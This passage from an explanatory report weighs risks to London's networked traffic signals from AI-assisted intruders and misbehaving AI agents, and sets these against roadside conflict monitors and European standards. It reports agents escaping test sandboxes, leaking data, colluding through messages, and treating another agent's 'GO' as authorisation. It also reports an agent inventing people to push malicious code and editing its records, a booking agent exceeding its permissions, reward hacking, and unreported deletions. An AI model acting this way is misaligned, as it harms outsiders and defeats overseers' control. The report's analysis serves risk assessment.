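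For infrastructure, the cost matters more than the perfect record. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. If c is $168 and a real network were so much harder that only one attempt in a hundred worked, a break-in would cost about $17,000 in computing. A criminal group or an angry individual with savings could afford that. This estimate leaves out the attackers' own time and assumes that they can keep trying after each failure, which an alert defender would try to prevent.

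The test had no such defender. The range had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and used software updates from before September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how easily they get into one.

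The range also differs from London's traffic system in that it ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud accounts and no real users. London's hosted platform could be harder to attack, because an intruder would face a hosting company's defences, or easier, because the intruder might need only one employee's login.

Zero Energy contained no physical equipment. An earlier AISI range called Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, so it is closer to traffic signals. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. In April 2026, AISI found that the earlier version could complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, also in 3 of 10 attempts. Human experts would need about 20 hours for that attack,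 according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Eight months later, two models reliably got through a much better defended network.

The models' makers restrict hacking in the public versions, but results with the safeguards off still matter outside a laboratory because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker's supervision. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests. The institute has since measured a narrower gap, but it warned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they keep following at roughly the old pace, attackers will have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027.

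### Attacks on infrastructure operators

Attackers are already using weaker tools of this kind. On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed cases in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. The victims included operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. The attackers used agents that search for weaknesses, choose tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step. If a defence stops one method, the agent can switch to another.

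Two days later the centre's head, Florian Schütz, gave figures. EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026) reports that three of the five attacks targeted infrastructure operators and two of those three succeeded. None of the five caused significant disruption. The centre's first notice had said that every attack it knew of succeeded, so it presumably learned of the failed one later. The notice also refers to breached "IT systems", which for a railway or a power company may mean email and accounts rather than the operational technology that moves a switch.

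Italy's warning came at almost the same time and put more emphasis on scale. CSIRT Italia, the national cybersecurity agency's incident response team, described AI agents that can compromise many systems within a few hours, according to Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026). *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* (Faisal, 2026) adds that several agents worked in parallel. In Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026), the agency's director, Andrea Quacivi, urged the heads of companies and public bodies to deal with their outdated systems at once, because the weaknesses in them could be fatal.

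Familiar techniques were enough for these agents. The Swiss NCSC lists default passwords, easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, which are similar to the weaknesses the Michigan team found in 2014. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Schütz as saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

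That should partly reassure a well-run transport authority. The Swiss centre recommends installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. The supplier of London's central platform could perhaps manage that, but updating thousands of roadside cabinets that quickly would be harder. Where the rules require an engineer to activate changes on site, an intruder can't rewrite a controller remotely, but the requirement also keeps the authority from making quick remote repairs.

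Defenders have one advantage for now: the attackers' tools try so many things that a competent security team should notice them, though the British centre warns that future versions may be stealthier. This advantage helps only if someone is monitoring the network. In authorised tests, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency broke into two infrastructure organisations and gained wide control of their networks. Only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

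Defenders can also use AI. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (Geller, 2026) describes a Google subsidiary that looks for flaws at railways, hospitals and other operators, and has invited all infrastructure operators to apply for free scans. An authority could use such a scan to find and replace weak passwords, which the Swiss and Italian attackers relied on. But finding a flaw is usually quicker than fixing it in equipment that has to keep working. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the British centre, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, partly because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences.

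Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has become steadily more worried. In early November it warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

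### Why so few attacks on traffic lights?

If signals are so easy to break into, one would expect more people to have done it. Few cases of hostile signal control are public, and the best documented is still the one in Los Angeles. The Michigan researchers published their findings in 2014, when more than 40 states used similar networks. No known wave of attacks followed, though the networks apparently remained vulnerable for much of the time since.

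Motive probably explains much of this. Most cybercriminals want money, and it is easier to extort by stealing data or locking an office network than by causing a traffic jam. Hostile states are the most likely to want a city at a standstill, but they have reason to save such access for a crisis. Some incidents may also have gone unrecognised, because a junction with bad timings looks much the same whether the cause is an intruder or a broken detector.

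A rough calculation from the record puts an upper limit on the risk. Suppose that 100 large cities had run networked signals for 20 years without a hostile city-wide takeover. With no events in 2,000 city-years, the annual risk for one city would be at most about 3/2,000, or one in 670, with 95 per cent confidence. For London that would mean at most a 1.5 per cent chance over a decade. A risk of that size justifies precautions, but it would hardly justify giving up savings of £200 million a year.

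Cheap AI attacks cast doubt on the calculation's assumption that the annual risk stays constant. In those 20 years, an attacker needed a motive and either rare skills or an insider's knowledge. If the ability to attack costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, the number of attackers depends mainly on how many people have a motive. Nobody has good figures for that, but the Los Angeles case suggests that a grievance at work can be enough.

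## The view that the agent's own behaviour is the main danger

London's lights could also turn red without an intruder. Seven of the 17 flaws that Gao and Liu found in signal software needed no attacker, but those were ordinary bugs, which programmers can find and correct. Some AI researchers worry more about agents that have no bugs and that nobody has hacked. Such an agent works towards the goal its designers wrote down, but it may achieve it in a way they never wanted.

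Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, made this case in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly used methods their operators hadn't authorised, even though the developers stand to lose billions if their models do this. He concluded that the problem is hard to fix.

Harm from the agent's own behaviour has four main causes. Designers may choose the goal badly, the agent may meet conditions unlike those in its training, or many agents may interact in ways nobody planned. The fourth cause, and the only one that requires advanced AI, is that a capable agent may break rules to finish its task.

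### A badly chosen goal

Suppose that designers use reinforcement learning to train a controller for one junction, and that they give it this score for each hour:

score = −(100 × collisions + vehicle-hours of delay)

A vehicle-hour is one vehicle waiting for an hour, or 60 vehicles waiting for a minute each. The designers record each vehicle's delay when it leaves the junction, which seems natural because nobody knows its total delay until then.

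In normal operation, 1,200 vehicles an hour pass through with an average delay of 30 seconds, or 10 vehicle-hours in total. With 0.02 collisions an hour, the score is −(2 + 10), or −12. (This collision rate is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the controller holds every approach at red, no vehicles collide and none leave, so no delay is recorded and the score is 0, the highest possible.

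The designers can correct this by counting vehicles that are still waiting. If 1,200 vehicles arrive evenly over an hour in which every light is red, they wait half an hour each on average, or 600 vehicle-hours in total.

| One hour at the junction | Collisions | Delay counted (vehicle-hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.02 | 10 | −12 |
| All-red, delay counted on leaving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
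| All-red, waiting vehicles counted | 0 | 600 | −600 |

Training could find the all-red solution without any planning. The faulty score leaves out the delay of any vehicle that has not left by the end of a run. Runs with slightly longer reds therefore score slightly better, and training gradually makes long reds more common.

The same mistake can also have effects that are harder to notice than an all-red junction, which a tester would spot within minutes. Suppose 20 of the 1,200 vehicles come from a side road. If the controller never gives that road a green, the faulty score leaves out those 20 drivers' delay and improves because everyone else waits less. The average delay of the vehicles that got through also falls, and a tester would probably check that figure first. Counting the waiting vehicles would add 10 vehicle-hours of delay in the first hour, as much as the whole junction normally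 has.

Even under the corrected score, saving three seconds for each of 1,200 vehicles offsets keeping one driver at a red light for an hour, because both amount to one vehicle-hour.

Too high a weight on collisions can also bring the original problem back. If the weight is w, an hour of normal running scores −(0.02w + 10), and an hour of all-red scores better once w exceeds 29,500. Designers who valued a vehicle-hour at £20 and a fatal collision at £2 million would get a weight of 100,000. If they also applied that weight to every minor scrape, all-red would again score better.

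The Aston University controller avoids the simplest form of this mistake, because its score falls with every waiting car. But designers have made such mistakes for years. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which the software learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

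### Conditions unlike the training

The simulator can be wrong as well as the score. Suppose the simulated drivers in the example wait at a red light for as long as it lasts. Real drivers would start to creep through after some minutes. If 72 of them drove through after waiting ten minutes each, the record would gain 12 vehicle-hours of delay, and keeping every light red would lose its advantage even under the faulty score. But a controller that has finished training would not adjust to this. It would keep the lights red because that scored well in simulation, and collisions might well increase.

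Less contrived examples have already come up, such as the Aston system's trouble with snow and Royal Mail lorries. Driverless cars could have a similar problem. Yasseri (2017) argues in *Never mind killer robots* that nobody knows how a car trained in Germany would deal with the written rules and unwritten customs of cars trained in Italy, so even crossing a junction could become dangerous. This is conjecture without data, but a signal controller trained on Salford's traffic could have much the same difficulty in Soho.

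A language-model agent may also be wrong about whether its actions affect real systems. Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue*, an article for city planners, describes a test in which a Google Gemini model logged into three outside systems, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were offline, but an outside firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

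Anthropic's three cases came from 141,006 test runs, a low rate of about one in 47,000. In one case, though, harmful software ran on 15 real systems before it was removed an hour later.

TfL would presumably test any agent in a simulation of London before connecting it to the city's real systems. The test would be good evidence only if the agent behaved the same way in both. It would overstate the danger of an agent that took risks only in simulations, and understate the danger of one that was careful only when it detected a test.

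### Interaction between many agents

Agents that each behave well can still produce bad results together. Yasseri and his colleagues studied the bots that edit Wikipedia, which are simple programs that follow well-established rules and are all meant to improve the encyclopaedia. The researchers found pairs of bots that had been undoing each other's edits for several years without anyone noticing. Wikipedia had no central system to coordinate the people who ran the bots. The bots worked together much better on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, although the rules and technology were similar, and Yasseri puts this down to differences between the people in charge.

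He also argues that unpredictability grows exponentially as more agents join a system. He gives no measurements, and the claim probably overstates the problem for traffic lights, because a junction mainly affects its neighbours. London also has the central coordination that Wikipedia lacked.

The risk is greater where the systems have different owners. Suppose an agent lengthens the green on one of two parallel roads. Navigation apps detect the shorter journey and route more cars that way, the queue grows, and the agent lengthens the green again. Drivers on the side streets wait longer each time, although both systems are working as intended. TfL could monitor its own agent, but it doesn't run the apps. The Wikipedia bots went unnoticed for years even though every edit was publicly recorded, and this loop could be harder to spot because slow traffic has many ordinary explanations.

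Language-model agents can influence each other more directly, by exchanging messages, as they did in the largest incident that AI developers and governments disclosed in summer 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and meant them to work separately. But it had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

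The agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI had set up for another purpose, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for the answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and login details. They copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its products or customer data.

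The agents spent days on break-ins, most of which did not improve their scores. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent got it. OpenAI's version had no such check. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

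The messages also changed what some agents did. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its task did not cover harming a real company's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop transfers of private data. In traffic systems made up of cooperating agents, like Chaoyang's, a second agent is a poor check on the first if it accepts instructions from any agent that sounds confident.

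OpenAI staff missed several warnings. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. In early July, security staff rebuilt the internal service after an outage, which wiped the messages. The staff leading that work didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI didn't detect the later activity until 19 July.

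Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

### The British test and the Australian gym

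Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed a smaller incident of its own in August. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

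In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone objected, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of its security team noticing the unusual traffic.

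One of the 10 runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about a fifth of them. That fraction is not a general rate, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also made the exercise harder than it intended, because a faulty instruction in some runs suggested that no legitimate solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

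The third incident involved ordinary use. An Australian man asked an AI assistant to book him into a popular gym class. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) identifies the software as OpenClaw, an agent program running on Anthropic's Claude. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the man then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and it removed a stranger from the list.

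After ABC News reported the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026). The agency called this an example of specification gaming, which means finding a loophole that technically meets the goal.

The harm was trivial, but the gym case may be the most useful of the three for a transport authority. Nobody had asked the assistant to hack anything, and the user presumably wanted only what any customer wants. A traffic agent told to get an ambulance across London quickly would face similar choices if it found a way to exceed its permissions. It could do more damage than the gym assistant, because each light it turned green for the ambulance would hold other people at red.

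### How often agents cheat

Three incidents are too few to show how common this behaviour is. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measured how often 20 models cheated when tested as agents on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

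The rates varied enormously. Gray Swan's tracker supplies the figures for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models below, and Faisal gives the others.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
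| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A traffic agent that handled 50 incidents a day would cheat about once every two and a half days at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and about 31 times a day at 62.8 per cent. The true numbers would probably be lower, because scenarios designed to measure cheating presumably offer more chances to cheat than a normal working day. The rates are also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

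Still, the choice of model clearly matters a great deal. An authority that wanted quick, cheap decisions might choose a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the worst result.

A low rate on ordinary tasks may not hold on harder ones. In July 2026, AISI published a study of cheating in its own hacking tests, counting any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, but every model did so at least once, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. This suggests that telling an agent the rules is not enough to make it follow them. The institute also warned that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable.

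After the summer's incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made more unauthorised attacks than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) reports the rate in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The filters against hacking were off, so the figure measures what the model attempted, not what a customer would see.

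### How far the incidents apply to traffic lights

Critics of this view attribute the worst incidents more to the tests than to the agents. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in the same article that the incidents had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents properly in any of them.

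OpenAI's follow-up work supports the critics. When the company repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring system, which had not covered these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A transport authority would have good reason to keep such protections on, because it does not need to measure its traffic agent's hacking ability.

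The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved, and rates 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and the site does not count the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller but more selective. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception.

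A stronger objection is that London's traffic software has very little in common with these agents. SCOOT can adjust timings, but it cannot write a message, open an account or search another company's server, and making it better at its job would not change that. Even a learned controller that picks the next stage from a short list could not improvise as OpenAI's agents did. For such software, the fear that an agent will break rules to finish its task is mostly misplaced.

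The objection doesn't rule out the other three causes. A controller that can only choose signal stages could still give a side road too little green time because its score left out the cars waiting there, misread a street covered in snow, or create a feedback loop with navigation apps.

It also assumes that the list of permitted actions is accurate. OpenAI wrongly believed that its agents had no internet access, and the outside firm that tested Claude made the same mistake about its test environment. An authority might intend an agent only to set timings within limits, but give it an account on the central system that can also command stages. SCOOT would never use the extra permission, but a language-model agent trying to clear a jam might, particularly if changing the timings had not worked.

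## The view that fixed limits at each junction contain the harm

Signal engineers answer fears about both intruders and software agents by pointing to simple equipment in the roadside cabinet that blocks dangerous requests. This equipment applies the same rules whether a request comes from SCOOT, an intruder or a language model that has made a mistake.

This protection doesn't depend on predicting what an AI system will do, which matters because nobody could list everything a language model might try. Equipment that monitors 16 separately signalled movements has 120 possible pairs (16 × 15 ÷ 2), and an engineer can decide for each pair whether the vehicles or pedestrians would collide.

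The central system can also send only a limited range of requests. Siemens' *ST950 General Handbook* (2015), which covers a controller on the British market, explains that the centre normally sends two 8-bit control words, or 16 on-off signals. These allow at most 65,536 different messages, which request stages rather than switch individual lamps. An agent working through this link would have the same 16 signals as SCOOT, however capable it was.

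### How a conflict monitor works

If a bug or a wiring fault gives green to north–south and east–west traffic at once, a separate device in an American traffic-signal cabinet, the malfunction management unit, should detect it. Washington State's transport department also calls this device a "conflict monitor" (WSDOT, 2024). Eberle Design's *MMU2-16LE Series SmartMonitor NEMA TS-2 MMU2 Enhanced Malfunction Management Unit Operations Manual* (2016) describes one model in detail, and Western Systems still advertises it in *Smart Monitor MMU2-16LE Series* (2026).

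Engineers set the unit's table of forbidden combinations by soldering wire links onto a removable card. Each link permits one pair of movements to run together, and the unit forbids every other pair. In North Carolina, by contrast, the card arrives with every link in place, and removing a link permits that pair, according to NCDOT's *2018 Conflict Monitor Programming*. Both designs forbid every pair at the start, so if an engineer overlooks a permitted pair, the mistake trips the monitor instead of risking a collision.

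The unit detects which lamps are on by measuring the voltage on their supply wires at least 32 times in each mains cycle. It therefore checks the signals the junction is actually showing, rather than the ones the controller commanded. However, Siemens warns that modern LED signals use so little power that a stray voltage left on a wire can look like a lit lamp and cause a false alarm.

The monitor also has to ignore very brief faults. EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual*, which covers another Eberle Design unit, says a conflict must typically last about 350 milliseconds before the unit acts. A car at 30 miles an hour travels just under five metres in that time. If a faulty green flickered on for 100 milliseconds at a time, no single pulse would reach that limit, so the unit adds repeated pulses together and treats them as one fault.

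When the monitor acts, it releases a relay, and the cabinet's wiring disconnects the lamps from normal control and makes them flash. The monitor has to hold the relay in place during normal operation, so the lights also flash if the monitor loses power. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* specifies flashing red on every approach, which American drivers treat as a stop sign.

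After a conflict, the lights keep flashing until someone resets the monitor, even if the power fails and returns. Under a City of Toronto procedure (2017), the technician traces and repairs the fault and records it in the controller's logbook before resetting the monitor. The technician then advances the controller to the main road's amber and waits for a gap in the traffic before restoring normal signals.

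### British practice

British controllers usually have this protection built in. The ST950's two processors both check for conflicting greens and for a green that conflicts with an amber. Siemens says either fault always leads to a shutdown request. The signals then normally go dark instead of flashing.

A British-style controller can flash its lights after a failure if the customer wants it to. Siemens' *ST950 ICM Handbook* (2018) shows switches on the lamp cards that select red or amber for each phase. But for the lights to flash, the red and amber lamps must stay powered after the controller has given up control of their supply. Siemens tells customers that they must accept some risks, such as a red that stays on, or a green that flashes because a fault has connected it to a flashing amber. Turning all the lights off would prevent wrong signals but leave drivers without guidance.

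The American arrangement protects better against a fault in the controller as a whole, because the monitor is a separate device with its own settings. The British arrangement has fewer parts to install and connect, and still protects against the failure of one processor.

### What the European standards require

*Traffic signal controllers* (2017), better known as EN 12675, sets the functional safety requirements for controllers, meaning that they must respond safely when something goes wrong. The European standards committee, CEN, confirmed the standard in July 2024, and Britain has adopted an identical version. The ST950 also follows a British specification, TR 2500.

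The standard's main concern is conflicting signals. Its introduction, in the edition from the Slovenian standards body SIST (2017), lists four possible failures:

- The junction fails to show a red.
- Conflicting traffic gets green at the same time.
- The signals appear in the wrong order.
- The signals have the wrong timing.

Under EN 12675, a controller must check its own outputs, logic and inputs for faults. If a major fault means it can no longer guarantee safe operation, it must switch to a failure mode, defined as flashing yellow or signals off. Countries choose among several classes of requirement, so two controllers that both meet the standard may respond differently to the same fault.

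EN 50556 is the electrical counterpart. iTeh Standards' *Road traffic signal systems*, which reproduces the standard's opening clauses, describes a failure mode analysis in which designers examine each way the equipment can fail and make sure that a dangerous signal either can't occur or can't continue. For example, a weak power supply might stop the monitoring circuits while the lamps stay lit, so the controller should switch to a safe state before the voltage falls that far.

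EN 12675's list of failures does not include a red that lasts too long. It does include "wrong timing", but the standard defines safety timings as settings whose errors can affect safety, and engineers generally apply this to times that are too short. The list isn't exhaustive, so a national authority could presumably add a limit on how long every approach may stay red.

Under EN 50556, a failed junction may switch all its signals off or flash them red or yellow, as a warning to road users to proceed carefully or give way. Neither standard's failure state is a steady red on every approach, so a junction that has failed safely still lets traffic through, though slowly.

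### Five commands at one junction

The table shows how these protections apply to five commands. The British entries are for a junction with an ST950 where the central system can command stages. The American entries are for a junction with a unit like Eberle Design's, and they describe what happens if the controller carries out the command.

| Command | Does the equipment block it? | Conditions | What follows |
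|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | Yes, in both countries | The table of permitted pairs must be correct | The British controller ignores the request. If a fault lights both greens anyway, the British junction goes dark and the American one flashes |
| Too short an intergreen | Yes in Britain, partly in America | The stored intergreen must be correct. The American check must be switched on, and the gap must be below its minimum | The British controller waits for the full intergreen. The American junction flashes |
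| One approach starved of green | Normally no | The central system keeps control of the junction | A queue grows on one approach while other traffic moves |
| All-red | No | The junction must have a stage that stops all vehicles, and the central system must be able to request it | Every vehicle waits for as long as the stage lasts |
| Lights off | No in Britain, yes in America | A British junction needs a part-time mode that switches the lights off. The American check for missing lamps must be on | The British junction stays dark. The American one flashes after the lights have been off for at least 0.7 seconds |

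The engineers' case is strongest for conflicting greens and short intergreens, the two commands most likely to cause a crash within seconds. To change the minimum greens or intergreens stored in a Siemens ST950, someone has to press a button on the front of the controller. British users can't change the amber or red-with-amber periods with the engineer's handset at all. An agent could not use a stage request to save two seconds at every change of stage.

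The American unit is less precise about intergreens. It checks that the amber, and the amber and red together, last for a minimum time, but the minimum seems to be the same at every junction. A five-second gap could therefore pass the check at a wide junction that needs seven seconds to clear.

Denying one approach a green light is much easier, because controllers often skip greens for good reasons. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, an American federal guide, explains that a controller that responds to traffic skips a phase if it detects no vehicles or pedestrians. If a side road gets no green at three in the morning, its signal is probably working properly.

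Under vehicle actuation, maximum green timers limit how long the main road can stay green, so that traffic on the side road gets a turn. But these timers normally have no effect when a Siemens ST950 controller is under central control. Siemens does not say why, though a central system may well need long greens to coordinate a busy road. An agent that controlled the central system would therefore face fewer limits on green time than the junction's own software does.

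The last row of the table shows that the two countries differ on what counts as safe. The American unit treats a movement with no lamp lit as a fault, but must not react if this lasts less than 0.7 seconds, according to Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit Operations Manual*. In Britain, the controller turns the signals off after a major fault, so it has no safer state to switch to.

### Why a long red passes every check

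Junctions use all-red in normal operation, so a monitor that treated every all-red as a fault would be useless. Siemens puts an ALL RED button on the ST950's manual panel so that a person at the cabinet can stop all the traffic.

Suppose that an American junction has shown red to everyone for an hour, including pedestrians. The main checks in Eberle Design's unit would all find it in order:

- No green, amber or walk signal is on, so nothing conflicts.
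- Every movement has a lit lamp.
- No movement shows two colours at once.
- The gap since the last green is far longer than the minimum.
- The controller is still sending the unit a message about every 100 milliseconds.

The unit detects no fault because it was designed to prevent collisions, and keeping traffic moving is a different task. Let gᵢ(t) be 1 when movement i has a green at time t, and 0 when it does not. Preventing conflicting greens requires

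gᵢ(t) · gⱼ(t) = 0

at every moment, for every pair of movements i and j that conflict. Keeping traffic moving requires something like

wᵢ(t) ≤ Wᵢ

for every movement, where wᵢ(t) is how long the first person in the queue has been waiting and Wᵢ is the longest wait that engineers will accept. All-red makes every g zero, so it meets the first condition perfectly. It breaks the second as soon as somebody has waited longer than Wᵢ.

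An excessive wait is also harder to detect than conflicting greens. The equipment can detect conflicting greens within a fraction of a second from lamp voltages alone. To detect an excessive wait, it needs a clock and reliable information about who is waiting, and the American unit monitors lamps and power supplies, not queues.

A traffic jam is better than a crash, but red lights prevent collisions only while people obey them, which may be just a few minutes. Once drivers start to creep through, the monitor won't react to that danger either, because the lamp voltages will still be correct. Someone could also die without any collision if an ambulance is stuck in the queue. In some ways drivers would be better off if the controller broke down completely, because at a dark or flashing junction they at least know that they need to negotiate who goes first.

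### How fixed are the limits?

The engineers' case also assumes that the software sending the commands can't rewrite the limits. This is very nearly true of the American table of forbidden pairs, because it is set by soldered wires that no network message can change. Some newer monitors use removable memory instead. The *CMU-212 Cabinet Monitor Unit Operations Manual* describes one that reports a fault if its memory key is missing while the cabinet door is closed.

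Other parts of the American protection are easier to change. In Eberle Design's unit, a technician can use a menu to switch off the check for missing lamps, or the check on the combined amber and red time, for individual movements. The maker's software can also configure the unit, and some versions have an Ethernet port. Whether anyone could do this remotely presumably depends on what the authority has connected to that port. The controller can also send a status message that suspends the check for missing lamps, but not the check for conflicting greens. This makes sense when the controller is flashing the lights on purpose, but it means the missing-lamp check depends on the device it is meant to supervise.

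If one of the two processors in a British controller fails, the other can still shut the junction down, but both could make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong data. All the timings in an ST950 come from one configuration file. If the list of conflicts does too, a file that left out a pair of crossing movements could lead both processors to accept green signals for both at once. Such an omission is realistic, since one of the programs that Gao and Liu tested had an incomplete list of conflicts.

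The button on the controller protects individual safety timings, but a complete new configuration could replace them all. Siemens lists "Major configuration changes with signals on" among the ST950's features. The limits are therefore fixed only where national rules require an engineer to activate a new configuration at the roadside.

The European standards are of limited help here because they mainly address equipment that fails by accident. EN 50556, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, notes that software "cannot be falsified on its own" and attributes apparent corruption to hardware faults or "inadmissible influencing". The second phrase could include a deliberate attack, but it covers the subject very briefly. The standard also defines traffic safety data as data in non-volatile memory that directly affects road users' safety. Such memory keeps its contents when the power fails, but someone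 may still be able to overwrite them.

Better independence would make conflicting greens and short intergreens even less likely, but it would not prevent a long all-red, because an intruder or an agent can request one without changing any of the limits.

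## Could every light in London be turned red, and how fast could it be undone?

An all-red command passes every check in the roadside cabinet, so the damage depends on how many cabinets one actor could command at once and for how long. An intruder, a faulty program and an agent with a badly chosen goal would all need a connection to the sites, permission to request a stage that stops every vehicle, and controllers that keep showing that stage while the requests continue.

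### What one actor would need

Nobody could reach all 6,400 sites through the central system, because about 900 of them appear to lie outside it. If those sites run on their own, they would keep working normally during an attack, though drivers who got through them would soon meet a red light elsewhere.

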